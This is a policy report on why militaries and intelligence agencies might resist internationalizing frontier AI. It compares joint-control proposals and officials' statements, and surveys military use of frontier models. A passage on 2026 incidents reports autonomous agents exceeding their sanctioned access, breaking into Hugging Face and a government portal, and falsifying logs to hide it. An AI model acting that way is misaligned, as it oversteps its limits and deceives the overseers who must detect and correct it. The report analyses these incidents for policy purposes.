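# National security establishment objections to internationalizing frontier AI

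## What would internationalizing frontier AI ask militaries and intelligence agencies to give up?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the means to train and run them. A small number of companies build these models, nearly all of them in the United States and China. Since at least 2023 researchers, and lately some heads of government, have proposed internationalizing frontier AI, which means moving ownership of it, or decisions about it, from one state or its companies to a body that several states share. Most of these proponents hope to prevent a race in which developers neglect safety, or to keep any one government from holding the technology alone. A state's national security establishment (its armed forces, defence ministry and intelligence agencies, with the officials who direct them) would have to accept the shared body's decisions.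 How much it would give up varies widely between schemes, but they all depend on the same few technical facts.

### Models, chips and weights

A frontier model consists of numbers called weights. An automated training process sets them using huge quantities of data, so engineers do not write the model's behaviour line by line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions, and points out that nobody can adjust them by hand to give a model a particular goal. Changing a model in depth requires further training, which normally requires access to the weights.

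Researchers measure the computing power used in training in FLOP, or single arithmetical operations. Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, and thinks another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030. The data centre for such a run would hold tens of millions of advanced chips and draw five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. It would require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. This 2024 projection assumes that larger training runs keep yielding better models. The chips come from a very narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs them in the United States, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands and firms in Japan and South Korea handle other steps. The country with the best models therefore depends on its allies to make the next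 ones.

Running a finished model also takes specialised chips, but a single working copy needs far fewer of them than training did, which is why the weights matter so much. Miles Brundage calls them "just a list of numbers" in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, and a thief can copy them like any other file. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it for a new purpose and keep it going for as long as the hardware lasts. When a customer uses the same model through the owner's servers, the owner can alter it, forbid certain uses or end the service. Defence planners prize sovereign capability, meaning one that a state can use, change and keep running without another party's consent. For frontier AI, that mostly requires the weights and a data centre under national control.

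Guarding the model weights is a separate problem. RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of security for weights. The top two are meant to withstand determined state attackers. When Belfield wrote, no company had reached the third level.

### Forms of internationalization

The most sweeping proposals would put all frontier training in one place. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would outlaw all other training runs above a set amount of computing power and require cloud-computing companies to block them. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the amount used to train GPT-4. The consortium's scientists would work in a neutral country such as Singapore, in one of the most secure facilities on Earth, on machines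 without an internet connection, and each would see only part of the work. The United States and China might champion the scheme, and every other state could join.

Under the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, a defence ministry would lose nearly all control over frontier AI. It could not train a frontier model or pay a company to do so, it would have no better claim to the consortium's models than any other member, and the consortium's site would lie outside its jurisdiction. The paper expressly sets political feasibility aside, so it is best read as a description of an end state.

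Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the large AI companies that would be much closer to existing alliances. He concludes that the voting systems of the international bodies he considers all risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks Washington would more likely make the decisions and give its allies notice and a chance to comment. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and the US national security community would run their physical, cyber and personnel security. He compares the arrangement to the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft programme in which allies have limited access and the US government has first access to the advanced capabilities.

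The Pentagon would keep the final say but give up sole access and some secrecy, since allies who pay will want to know when a training run starts and what it produces. Those allies would have some influence even without a vote, because they could leave and take their money and perhaps their chips with them. But their defence ministries would be paying into a system that another country houses, guards and commands.

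Other schemes would include rivals without claiming a legal monopoly. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is a precedent of sorts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which discusses a joint AI "megaproject", lists the United States, China and Russia among ITER's seven funders.

 

Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has sketched a similar "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. Many countries and companies would pool their resources in a civilian project, starting with secure chips and data centres, then moving on to safety research, and only later combining their work on capabilities. He admits that military use is one of the hardest parts and that he is unsure how to handle it, and suggests that perhaps the project should include defensive military work. He also worries, conversely, that agencies brought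 in to test the project's security might end up controlling it. For an intelligence agency, the particular drawback of this form is that it would share a laboratory with the states it exists to watch.

An agreement can also leave models in national hands and only limit and inspect what each country does. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a detailed one. The agreement would be governed by a council that begins with the United States and China. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-grade chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. On its face, that rule covers a defence ministry's classified computing centres. Certain research would also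 have to stop, although *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on the same draft, lets developers keep serving existing models.

An army would therefore keep any current model it uses but would not get its successor. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up the American lead and risks leaking sensitive information. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts that lead over China at around seven months. He also expects signatories to insist on being able to withdraw, and recommends four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre build to date took. But intelligence agencies would gain some work, because the coalition would rely on them to find hidden chips and secret projects.

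Some joint projects make no such demands. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes that European states and partners such as Britain and Canada spend €30–35 billion over three years on a shared laboratory, which would have no monopoly on training. Seven European states launched a smaller, non-profit laboratory on 2 December 2026, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, and are considering a contribution of 100 million hours of chip time a year, or about 11,000 chips running day and night. A defence ministry gives up little by pooling money and machines, but difficulties arise when a scheme adds a ban on outside training, a foreign veto or an inspector.

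### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, combines several of these elements. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents the proposal as work in progress from a line of research that the organisation does not currently plan to pursue. The proposal is still specific enough to show what each party would hand over.

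The project would have nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, matter to the chip supply chain. China could join later as an ordinary member. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and of the votes, so it could make everyday decisions alone, but major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI.

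Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leadership of every founder would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology permits, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders to agree. MacAskill says both safeguards are meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once it has AGI.

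In summary, he would have members ban all frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty in his appendix is looser. It would let members train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, about fifty times the compute used to train GPT-4, if the project approved and could verify that the model would not gain the ability to automate AI research to any meaningful degree. A defence ministry might accept the draft treaty more easily than a full ban, though it would still have to explain its training plans to foreigners.

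Washington would run the project from day to day, but the date of a model's deployment and any release of its weights count as major decisions, so the Pentagon could not put a new model into service on American authority alone. The rules for the AI's behaviour should keep it from being loyal to any single country, which could make it harder for a military to trust. Non-members that respect the training limit would also receive a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty. Read strictly, that promise would cover much foreign intelligence collection and most offensive cyber operations. The draft has no clause specifically on military use, and it leaves open whether an armed force could run the project's model on its own classified network.

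### The losses compared

The table shows what the Pentagon stands to lose under each plan. The entries are inferences from the proposals, and no official has endorsed them as a list of grievances.

| Plan | Sole access | Final say on deployment | Secrecy | Freedom to train its own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global monopoly (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Lost | Passes to the consortium | Lost towards the consortium | Lost above the limit |
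| US-led partnership (Belfield) | Shared, with the US first | Kept, after consultation | Reduced towards allies | Kept at first; other projects merge in later |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Shared | Needs a two-thirds majority | Reduced towards founders | Needs approval above 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Project with rivals (Brundage) | Lost | Shared | Reduced towards rivals as well | Kept on paper, but the project aims to be far ahead |
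| Limits and inspection (Scher and colleagues) | Kept for existing models | Kept for existing models | Reduced towards inspectors | Lost above 10²⁴ FLOP |

Most other defence ministries would give up less. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own. Their ministries therefore have no sole access to frontier AI to lose, and Canada or the Netherlands might well gain control by taking a share in MacAskill's project. The United States and China, whose consent matters most, would lose the most.

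The United States and China have shown little interest in any of this. In September 2026, 22 political leaders called for the United Nations to consider a body that could set standards for frontier AI and verify compliance. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* points out that neither the American nor the Chinese leader signed. The two governments agreed instead on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* do not expect the talks to extend to technological cooperation. The United States has gone further with its partners, but on supply chains. Five of MacAskill's nine founders were among the ten signatories of a November 2026 declaration on the infrastructure behind AI, and News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) mentions no shared model among the declaration's terms.

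Few security officials have commented on a joint AI project, so the case against one has to draw partly on what their institutions do. That case consists of four objections. First, armed forces and intelligence agencies already rely on frontier AI, and a transfer of control could disrupt their work. Second, in a crisis, another member could withdraw, block or delay access to a system that troops need. Third, the same model serves civilian and military purposes, so a shared project could not easily allow civilian uses while excluding military ones. Fourth, joint development or inspection would expose secrets about the models and how the agencies use them.

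## Have security officials actually objected, and to what?

American defence officials have publicly refused several times to slow down AI. In their best-known statements, they discuss the pace of development and say little about who should own the result. A slowdown would leave a country with less capable AI than it could have had, whereas a joint project could build at full speed and divide control of what it built. An official could consistently reject a slowdown and accept a joint project, so it matters which proposal each was answering.

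### Replies to the calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI developers to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed calls to slow down. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital officer, responded at a Punchbowl News event on 23 September, hours before the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was due in the United States. According to MeriTalk, he granted that any technology carries risks but called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach. He said American technology firms were ahead and would stay ahead, and that the Pentagon wanted to use their commercial dominance for its own objectives.

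Senator Bernie Sanders had just introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place, and he had called on Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. MeriTalk reports Stanley's response to the calls for a slowdown in general, but no comment from him on a treaty or on developing AI jointly.

Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, had spoken a few days earlier. Politico published his remarks, and the Hungarian newspaper Népszava relayed them on 17 September. According to Népszava, Meink said that winning the AI race and staying ahead was probably one of the most important things the United States had to do, for both military and economic reasons, and that the country could not lose. Népszava contrasts his remarks with Amodei's essay, and the question here too was whether to slow down.

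Meink held this view before Amodei wrote about pacing. In his foreword to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* (2026), he writes that "we must accelerate" and expects every leader in the service to remove barriers to doing so. In a conference keynote, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Troy Meink on Air Force's Crewed-Uncrewed Force Design*, he said his department had to innovate faster than its adversaries. The Air Force intends to field at least 500 uncrewed combat aircraft by 2032, so one of his large programmes depends on the pace of AI development.

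Both men were also following orders. On 9 January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior commanders a strategy memo with the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes a line from it: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how reliably an AI system does what its makers intend. The memo covers how the department should adopt AI and is not a response to any outside proposal, but it is hard to see how an official bound by it could have welcomed Amodei's essay.

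The position predates the present administration. In spring 2023, an open letter asked laboratories to stop training more powerful models for six months. *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023) reports that John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, mentioned those who had "advocated for taking a knee for six months" and answered "No". Sherman was serving under President Biden, whose AI policy differed from Trump's in many other respects.

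Less official sources explain the reasoning. In August 2026, after more than 1,300 AI workers had called for a national slowdown, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that people inside the administration responded by asking "What about China?" They feared losing a lead they put at roughly six months. That same month, a recently departed senior official compared doing without Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws, to "unilateral disarmament". Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race* takes the remark from the New York Times. The official was discussing whether the government should stop using one company's product during a contract dispute, a much smaller matter than a national slowdown. People in national security circles seem to use the phrase readily whenever someone suggests giving up any kind of AI.

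### Would the same officials refuse to share?

Stanley's argument depends on the disarmament being "unilateral", which is dangerous because the rival keeps its weapons. If China accepted the same limits and the United States could check that China was keeping them, neither country would be disarming alone, and the dispute would be about whether the checks worked. His argument is therefore not an objection to a mutual agreement, which was part of what Sanders wanted.

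Talk of "dominance" and of a race that the country cannot lose is different, because it is about rank. An institution that aims to stay ahead of China has reason to refuse any arrangement that lets China catch up, whether or not AI development slows down. That would rule out both the CERN-like project with rivals that Brundage sketched and the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, who openly accept the loss of the American lead. This is an inference from stated aims, though a small one.

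It does not extend so easily to a project among allies. The United States would still lead under Belfield's partnership or MacAskill's plan, which gives it a 52% share, and it would draw the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment closer to its side. A Pentagon official could see either plan as a way to preserve dominance, but could also see a two-thirds vote on deploying a model as an intolerable delay. Stanley's and Meink's remarks fit both reactions, and neither was asked to choose between them.

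Part of the argument against a slowdown also applies to internationalization. Several schemes would forbid frontier training outside the joint project. For an air force with its own AI plans, such a ban would work like a pause, because its suppliers would have to stop training even if the joint project moved quickly. Officials who rejected a voluntary six-month halt would presumably dislike a permanent, legally binding one more.

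The speakers' jobs also limit what can be inferred from their statements. Stanley is responsible for spreading AI through the Pentagon and Meink runs one of its departments, and neither negotiates treaties. Both serve a president who had already dismissed the calls for a slowdown, so their statements cannot show what they would advise a president who wanted an agreement. Sherman's "No" suggests that the institution would be reluctant under either party, but it is one official's answer to a proposal that included no Chinese commitment.

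The closest to a direct objection to sharing comes from Trump himself, whom this report counts as part of the national security establishment because he is commander-in-chief. VOA reports that he does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China. He went further at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, where, according to a later VOA report, he declared American opposition to "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. American statements now use "super intelligence" for AI in general because Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term in September, as ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* explains. A body with binding votes over American models would presumably count as globalist regulation, but a commercial venture with allies, run from Washington,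 might not.

All these speakers are American, and their words do not show what the Chinese, Russian, British or French establishments think. According to *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* in The Cipher Brief, the US intelligence community's March 2026 threat assessment calls China the most capable competitor in AI and says it aims to displace the United States as the leader by 2030. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI in order to make decisions faster than its adversaries can. An army with that ambition would have its own reasons to distrust a shared authority. But these accounts come from a rival's intelligence agencies and an analyst in Washington, and an army's ambitions do not show what its government would sign. Britain and France, as middle powers, would have less to give up.

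### What former officials told OpenAI

People who have left office can speak more freely. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, February 2026), a paper by four OpenAI researchers, draws on interviews with senior national security figures and some experts on economics. The acknowledgements list 18 interviewees. Eleven are former American officials, including H. R. McMaster, once national security adviser; Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon; and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Four more hold senior posts at Los Alamos and Sandia, national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. One of the remaining three is OpenAI's own chief economist.

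None of them claimed to be able to predict how AI would change international security, or to know the best course of action. Pruet and colleagues conclude that the national security community has reached no consensus on what preserving international security will require. Shanahan described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared armed forces to a man with a feast in front of him and his jaw wired shut. He thought AI's effect on them would depend less on the technology than on how well they absorb it.

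This is far less confident than talk of a race that the country cannot lose, and it suggests that serving officials sound certain in public partly because of their positions. But it does not support a joint project. A defence ministry that does not know whether a technology will decide future wars has good reason to keep control of it until it finds out, and several interviewees wanted to work more closely with American AI companies, which would deepen national control.

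International agreements appear only briefly in the paper, as part of the researchers' own reasoning. They imagine two countries, one ahead of the other in AI. The leader can race ahead or sign an agreement that preserves rough parity, and the country behind can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI programme. If AI improves gradually as resources grow, the weaker country has little reason to attack, since it would lose by attacking and could live with waiting. If some threshold brings a sudden and decisive advantage, waiting may be worse for it than war, so an early attack becomes more tempting. The leader wants to keep its lead in both cases, because AI has value beyond defence.

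On this reasoning, a leading country's main security motive for accepting parity is fear of a pre-emptive attack, which is a strong motive only if capabilities arrive abruptly, so an official who expects gradual progress would see little to gain. Smaller countries might reason differently. Pruet and colleagues point out that if useful systems need far greater resources than anyone has yet invested, only the United States and perhaps China could build them, and other states could risk "military irrelevancy" without some international agreement. By that argument, a middle power's defence ministry should be more open to internationalization than the Pentagon.

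The study is weak evidence about what security officials would accept. The paper does not list its questions, explain how the interviewees were chosen, or count how many people held each view. None of the listed interviewees worked for an armed force, defence ministry or intelligence agency at the time, and all worked at American institutions. OpenAI also has a stake in the answers, because it sells AI to governments and the paper concludes that security leaders need better information from AI laboratories, which OpenAI is offering to provide. The finding of uncertainty could still be right, and a company looking for customers might have preferred a firmer conclusion. But a survey or wargame that put the text of a specific agreement before serving officers would be much more informative, particularly if it varied who else was a member and who held the model weights.

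### Racing as a security risk

Some people with a security background think the race itself endangers the country. Mark Beall, who worked on AI at the Pentagon during Trump's first term, made this case in a May 2025 talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025). He distinguishes the contest with China for economic and military supremacy, which he wants America to win, from humanity's race to build AGI before anyone knows how to steer it. He says the second race cannot be won with China, "only survived", and concludes that the United States probably needs a grand bargain with Beijing and a treaty on AGI.

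In the same talk, Beall also takes hawkish positions, calling for tighter export controls, faster military adoption of AI and plans to deter attacks on American data centres. He wants the treaty because he expects the race to lead to such attacks. He thinks a government that believed it was about to fall permanently behind might bomb a data centre, sabotage a training run or assassinate leading researchers. Pruet and colleagues derive much the same danger from their two-country model, and Beall says colleagues at RAND share his worry about conflict on the way to AGI.

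He also comes closer than Stanley or Meink to discussing a joint project. He says that if AGI threatened the constitutional order, the government might have to run development itself, on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with "allies and partners" able to "buy in". This would be an American project in which other countries would hold a stake, something like Belfield's partnership. Someone who wants to outcompete China can evidently favour both a treaty with Beijing and a shared project with allies, so an official's talk of racing isn't enough to establish their view of either. However, he was out of government when he said this, and he raises the project as an emergency measure.

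Rushing to adopt AI can also do damage inside a military. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a paper from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the Pentagon's National Defense University, warns that pressure to adopt AI quickly can reduce an institution's tolerance for deep evaluation and debate. The Pentagon's staffing is consistent with that warning. In *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, Oliverio (2026) reports congressional auditors' finding that the office chosen in 2022 to oversee the department's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

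A false intelligence report written with AI apparently almost caused a confrontation with China. In the spring of 2026 an analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and it answered, based on public information and secret intercepts, that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to write the report, which circulated widely in the military. Troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report and found it was false. CNN reported this, citing four unnamed sources, and The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* retells it. The Pentagon declined to discuss specific intelligence reports and said it was committed to rigorous verification. If the account is right, it is evidence against hurried adoption. A shared project would not have helped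 much, since an analyst can misuse an international model as easily as an American one.

The break-ins of 2026 bear more directly on who should control frontier AI. During what was meant to be a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models penetrated Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models and data, and then falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA cites both cases as examples of the risk that the United States and China now want to discuss. OpenAI is an American company subject to American law, so keeping frontier AI in national hands did not prevent these break-ins, one of which hit an allied government. Responding to the Pentagon's stance, Senator Richard Blumenthal said, according to Népszava, that an AI that breaks into systems and damages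 them threatens the Pentagon as much as any other organisation.

The incidents are a good argument for telling other governments quickly when an agent escapes, but a weaker one for joint ownership. The agents got out because a laboratory failed to contain them, and an international laboratory could fail in the same way. It might have stricter rules and less commercial pressure, but it would also have to consult more governments before shutting a system down.

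Security officials can draw the opposite lesson from the same threat, that the growing danger from AI is a reason to have the best model immediately and on their own terms. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who directs the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, said in September 2026 that vulnerabilities had increased tenfold as AI advanced, and he blamed years of postponed maintenance. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zekâ Pentagon'u köşeye sıkıştırdı* relays his remarks from the Washington Post. According to Hindustan Times, officials at the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, argue that finding and fixing such weaknesses in military systems would be much harder without Mythos.

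The Cipher Brief also questions the value of the lead that officials are anxious to protect, arguing that an advantage of three to seven months in model quality means little on the battlefield because armed forces take years to absorb a new technology. Danzig's image of the wired jaw supports the same conclusion. If they are right, the Pentagon would lose less by sharing a model with another country than talk of a race implies, since the partner would be just as slow to adopt it. But an armed force that has spent years building a model into its work will also want to be certain of keeping it, so the objection would then rest more on the reliability of supply than on the lead over China.

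### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The dialogue and the incident channel came out of the Trump–Xi summit in late September 2026. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Before the channel could work, each government would have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

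A security establishment can accept this much without giving up any capability, because each side keeps its models and decides what to disclose. Even so, Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries will allow, because America leads in AI and China is near enough to think it can catch up. This is about as close as a former security official comes to predicting how a joint project with China would fare, and it is pessimistic, although McGuire was assessing the summit and not a specific plan.

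The second understanding concerns military use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that Trump and Xi had agreed, at their meeting in China, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this, so the only public evidence is Bessent's account, and he does not run the armed forces. If the two leaders did agree, they were more willing to discuss a limit on military use of AI than the Pentagon's public statements in September would suggest.

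"Involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target, or that an officer approves a list of targets a machine drew up in seconds. Liao supports the understanding because he fears that commanders under wartime pressure will rely on whatever the machine recommends, but his reasoning also implies a need for clearly defined limits on which decisions humans must make. Until the two governments write down those limits, each army can decide for itself what the promise covers, using models that it doesn't share with the other side or open to inspection.

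## What do militaries and intelligence agencies already use frontier AI for?

A military that plans air strikes with frontier AI would lose more by handing it to a shared body today than one that barely uses it, and would want to know how long a replacement would take. The public evidence on how much militaries use frontier AI and how long it takes to replace is mostly American. There is a good deal of it for 2026, because the Pentagon spent more than seven months of that year removing one supplier, Anthropic, which had refused to drop two limits on military use of its models. The removal showed how far one company's model had spread through a large military and how hard it was to take out.

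Armed forces also use plenty of narrow AI, which internationalization would hardly affect. A typical image-recognition program, for example, falls far below the training limits in the proposals for joint control. Engineers train such a program on labelled pictures until it can mark, say, vehicles in a satellite photograph, and it can do nothing else. Frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT are general-purpose. They read and write text and computer code, so an agency can use the same model to work on intercepted messages, software flaws and travel claims.

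### The order to adopt

The strategy memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 set up seven projects in the Department of War. Each has a single leader, who must report progress every month and demonstrate something within six months. GenAI.mil is meant to give all three million of the department's civilian and military staff access to leading American models, at every level of classification. Enterprise Agents covers software agents, which are programs built on a model that carry out multi-step tasks without a person prompting each step. Agent Network would use agents in battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology firms to try out new tactics, and Ender's Foundry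 builds simulations. Project Grant concerns deterrence, but Hegseth's description of it, which ends in "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", doesn't make clear what the project will do.

His rule on updates would conflict with some plans for joint control. He wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying AI. An unnamed official told the New York Times that the department had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release (*U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*, 2026). The founders of MacAskill's project could perhaps hold their two-thirds vote on deployment within a month if they treated most votes as routine, but a member with doubts about a model's safety would want longer.

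Hegseth intends to draw on allies' access, capabilities, investments and insights, but nothing in the unclassified text of the memo gives them a say over American models. The department may not carry out all of the memo's instructions, and The Cipher Brief observes that the budget did not change to match them.

### Cyber operations

Attacking and defending a network begin the same way. A specialist works out which programs the network runs, searches their code for mistakes, tests whether those mistakes would let an intruder in, and then repairs or exploits them. Conventional scanners are good at recognising already catalogued flaws. A frontier model can also read unfamiliar code and suggest how it might fail, so it can take over much of the searching and testing, which is slow and requires scarce specialists.

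The National Security Agency has reportedly been using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. Axios reported that the agency had a preview version while Anthropic was still restricting the model to about 40 organisations because it considered the model's offensive abilities too dangerous for a broad release. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, which relays the Axios report, notes that the NSA falls under the Pentagon, whose lawyers had argued in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. The Financial Times later reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model. The ban on the company did not apply to this work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*.

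The US government uses frontier AI on its own networks to find weaknesses before an enemy does. In June 2026 a US official said that Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems during a red-team test, in which friendly experts play the attackers (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). This supports the NSA officials who argue that the Pentagon's systems would be harder to protect without the model, though the support is weaker if human testers or older tools would have found the same flaws.

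Accounts of its use on foreign networks differ. The Financial Times wrote of offensive operations, with China and Iran as possible targets. The New York Times described tests of whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. Hindustan Times, summarising that report, includes Russia and North Korea among the countries concerned and calls the agency's access experimental. The accounts may be closer than they sound, because an agency that checks whether a model can get into a real Chinese network has already done most of what an intruder does.

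If the NSA lost Mythos, it could go back to human specialists and scanners, or try another company's model. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wrote in March that she would consider exemptions from the Anthropic ban only for critical activities "where no viable alternative exists", as quoted in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. If the NSA got its exemption under that rule, its officials must have persuaded her that no substitute would do. Either way, the exemption suggests that Mythos was hard to replace, because the Pentagon was in a public fight with Anthropic and had good reason to show that it could manage without the company.

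John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, has said it would not be misplaced to compare AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons". The comparison is imperfect because, as The New York Times points out, private companies build AI and sell it widely. A model that finds software flaws is most useful to an intelligence agency while its rivals have nothing similar, and the newspaper reports that China may be only months from having its own. A joint project that included China would end that advantage at once, while one limited to the Five Eyes would reduce it much less, because the model would go to agencies that already share intelligence with the NSA.

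### Intelligence analysis and targeting

Satellites, drones and listening posts collect far more data than people can examine. Generally, image-recognition programs first mark objects in the pictures. Analysts then compare the marked objects with intercepted messages and earlier reports, decide what they are, and write a report for a commander. If the commander is choosing targets, officers then check the identification, consider whether a strike would be lawful, pick a weapon and give the order.

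The Pentagon's main platform for organising such material is Maven Smart System, operated by the American data company Palantir. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* reports, citing the BBC's sources, that analysts use Maven to review satellite images and drone footage. The material then went to Claude and other large language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. The models were therefore used between the collection of data and an officer's decision, a stage that consists largely of reading, comparing and writing.

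American forces used Claude in this way against Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. Before the attack, Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Mint's *US defence contractors are removing Anthropic's AI*. Two sources told CBS News that the military also used Claude in the strikes, though *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* says it was unclear exactly how. Manson and Eastland's *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk* cites people familiar with the matter who considered Claude central to the Iran operations.

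All these sources are anonymous, and "target identification" could range from listing buildings that fit a description to recommending which ones to bomb. But two senior officials confirmed on the record that the Pentagon depended on the model. Stanley said in March that it would take more than a month even to begin replacing the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake.

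If analysts lost every language model, they would have to do the reading and drafting themselves. The image-recognition programs would still work, but commanders would get fewer reports, and later. The false alarm over the Chinese ship suggests that some of those reports might be better without the models.

Analysts would lose much less if they could switch to a rival model. Michael told reporters on 10 September that other suppliers had taken over all the Maven work "months ago", and that the move away from Anthropic was about 90% complete. He thought Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

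*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, published by MyJoyOnline, gives a different account from BBC sources, who include former defence officials and contractors. They said the department was still using Claude in the last week of September for research, intelligence work and operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if the remaining use was outside Maven, but several of the sources mentioned Maven specifically. Michael was defending his department's policy, and contractors may have been defending products they had built around Claude. In any case, users' preferences are a poor guide to whether the new models identify targets as accurately as Claude did.

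### Weapons

Frontier models have a smaller direct role in weapons. A drone that finds its own target carries a camera and a small computer running narrow programs. One recognises the target, another follows it, and the flight controls steer towards it, often without a radio link because the enemy is jamming the signal. Frontier models usually run in data centres. The Cipher Brief explains that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides access only through the cloud, so nobody can build its models into weapons, sensors or field equipment. In a war, an enemy would quickly cut the connection.

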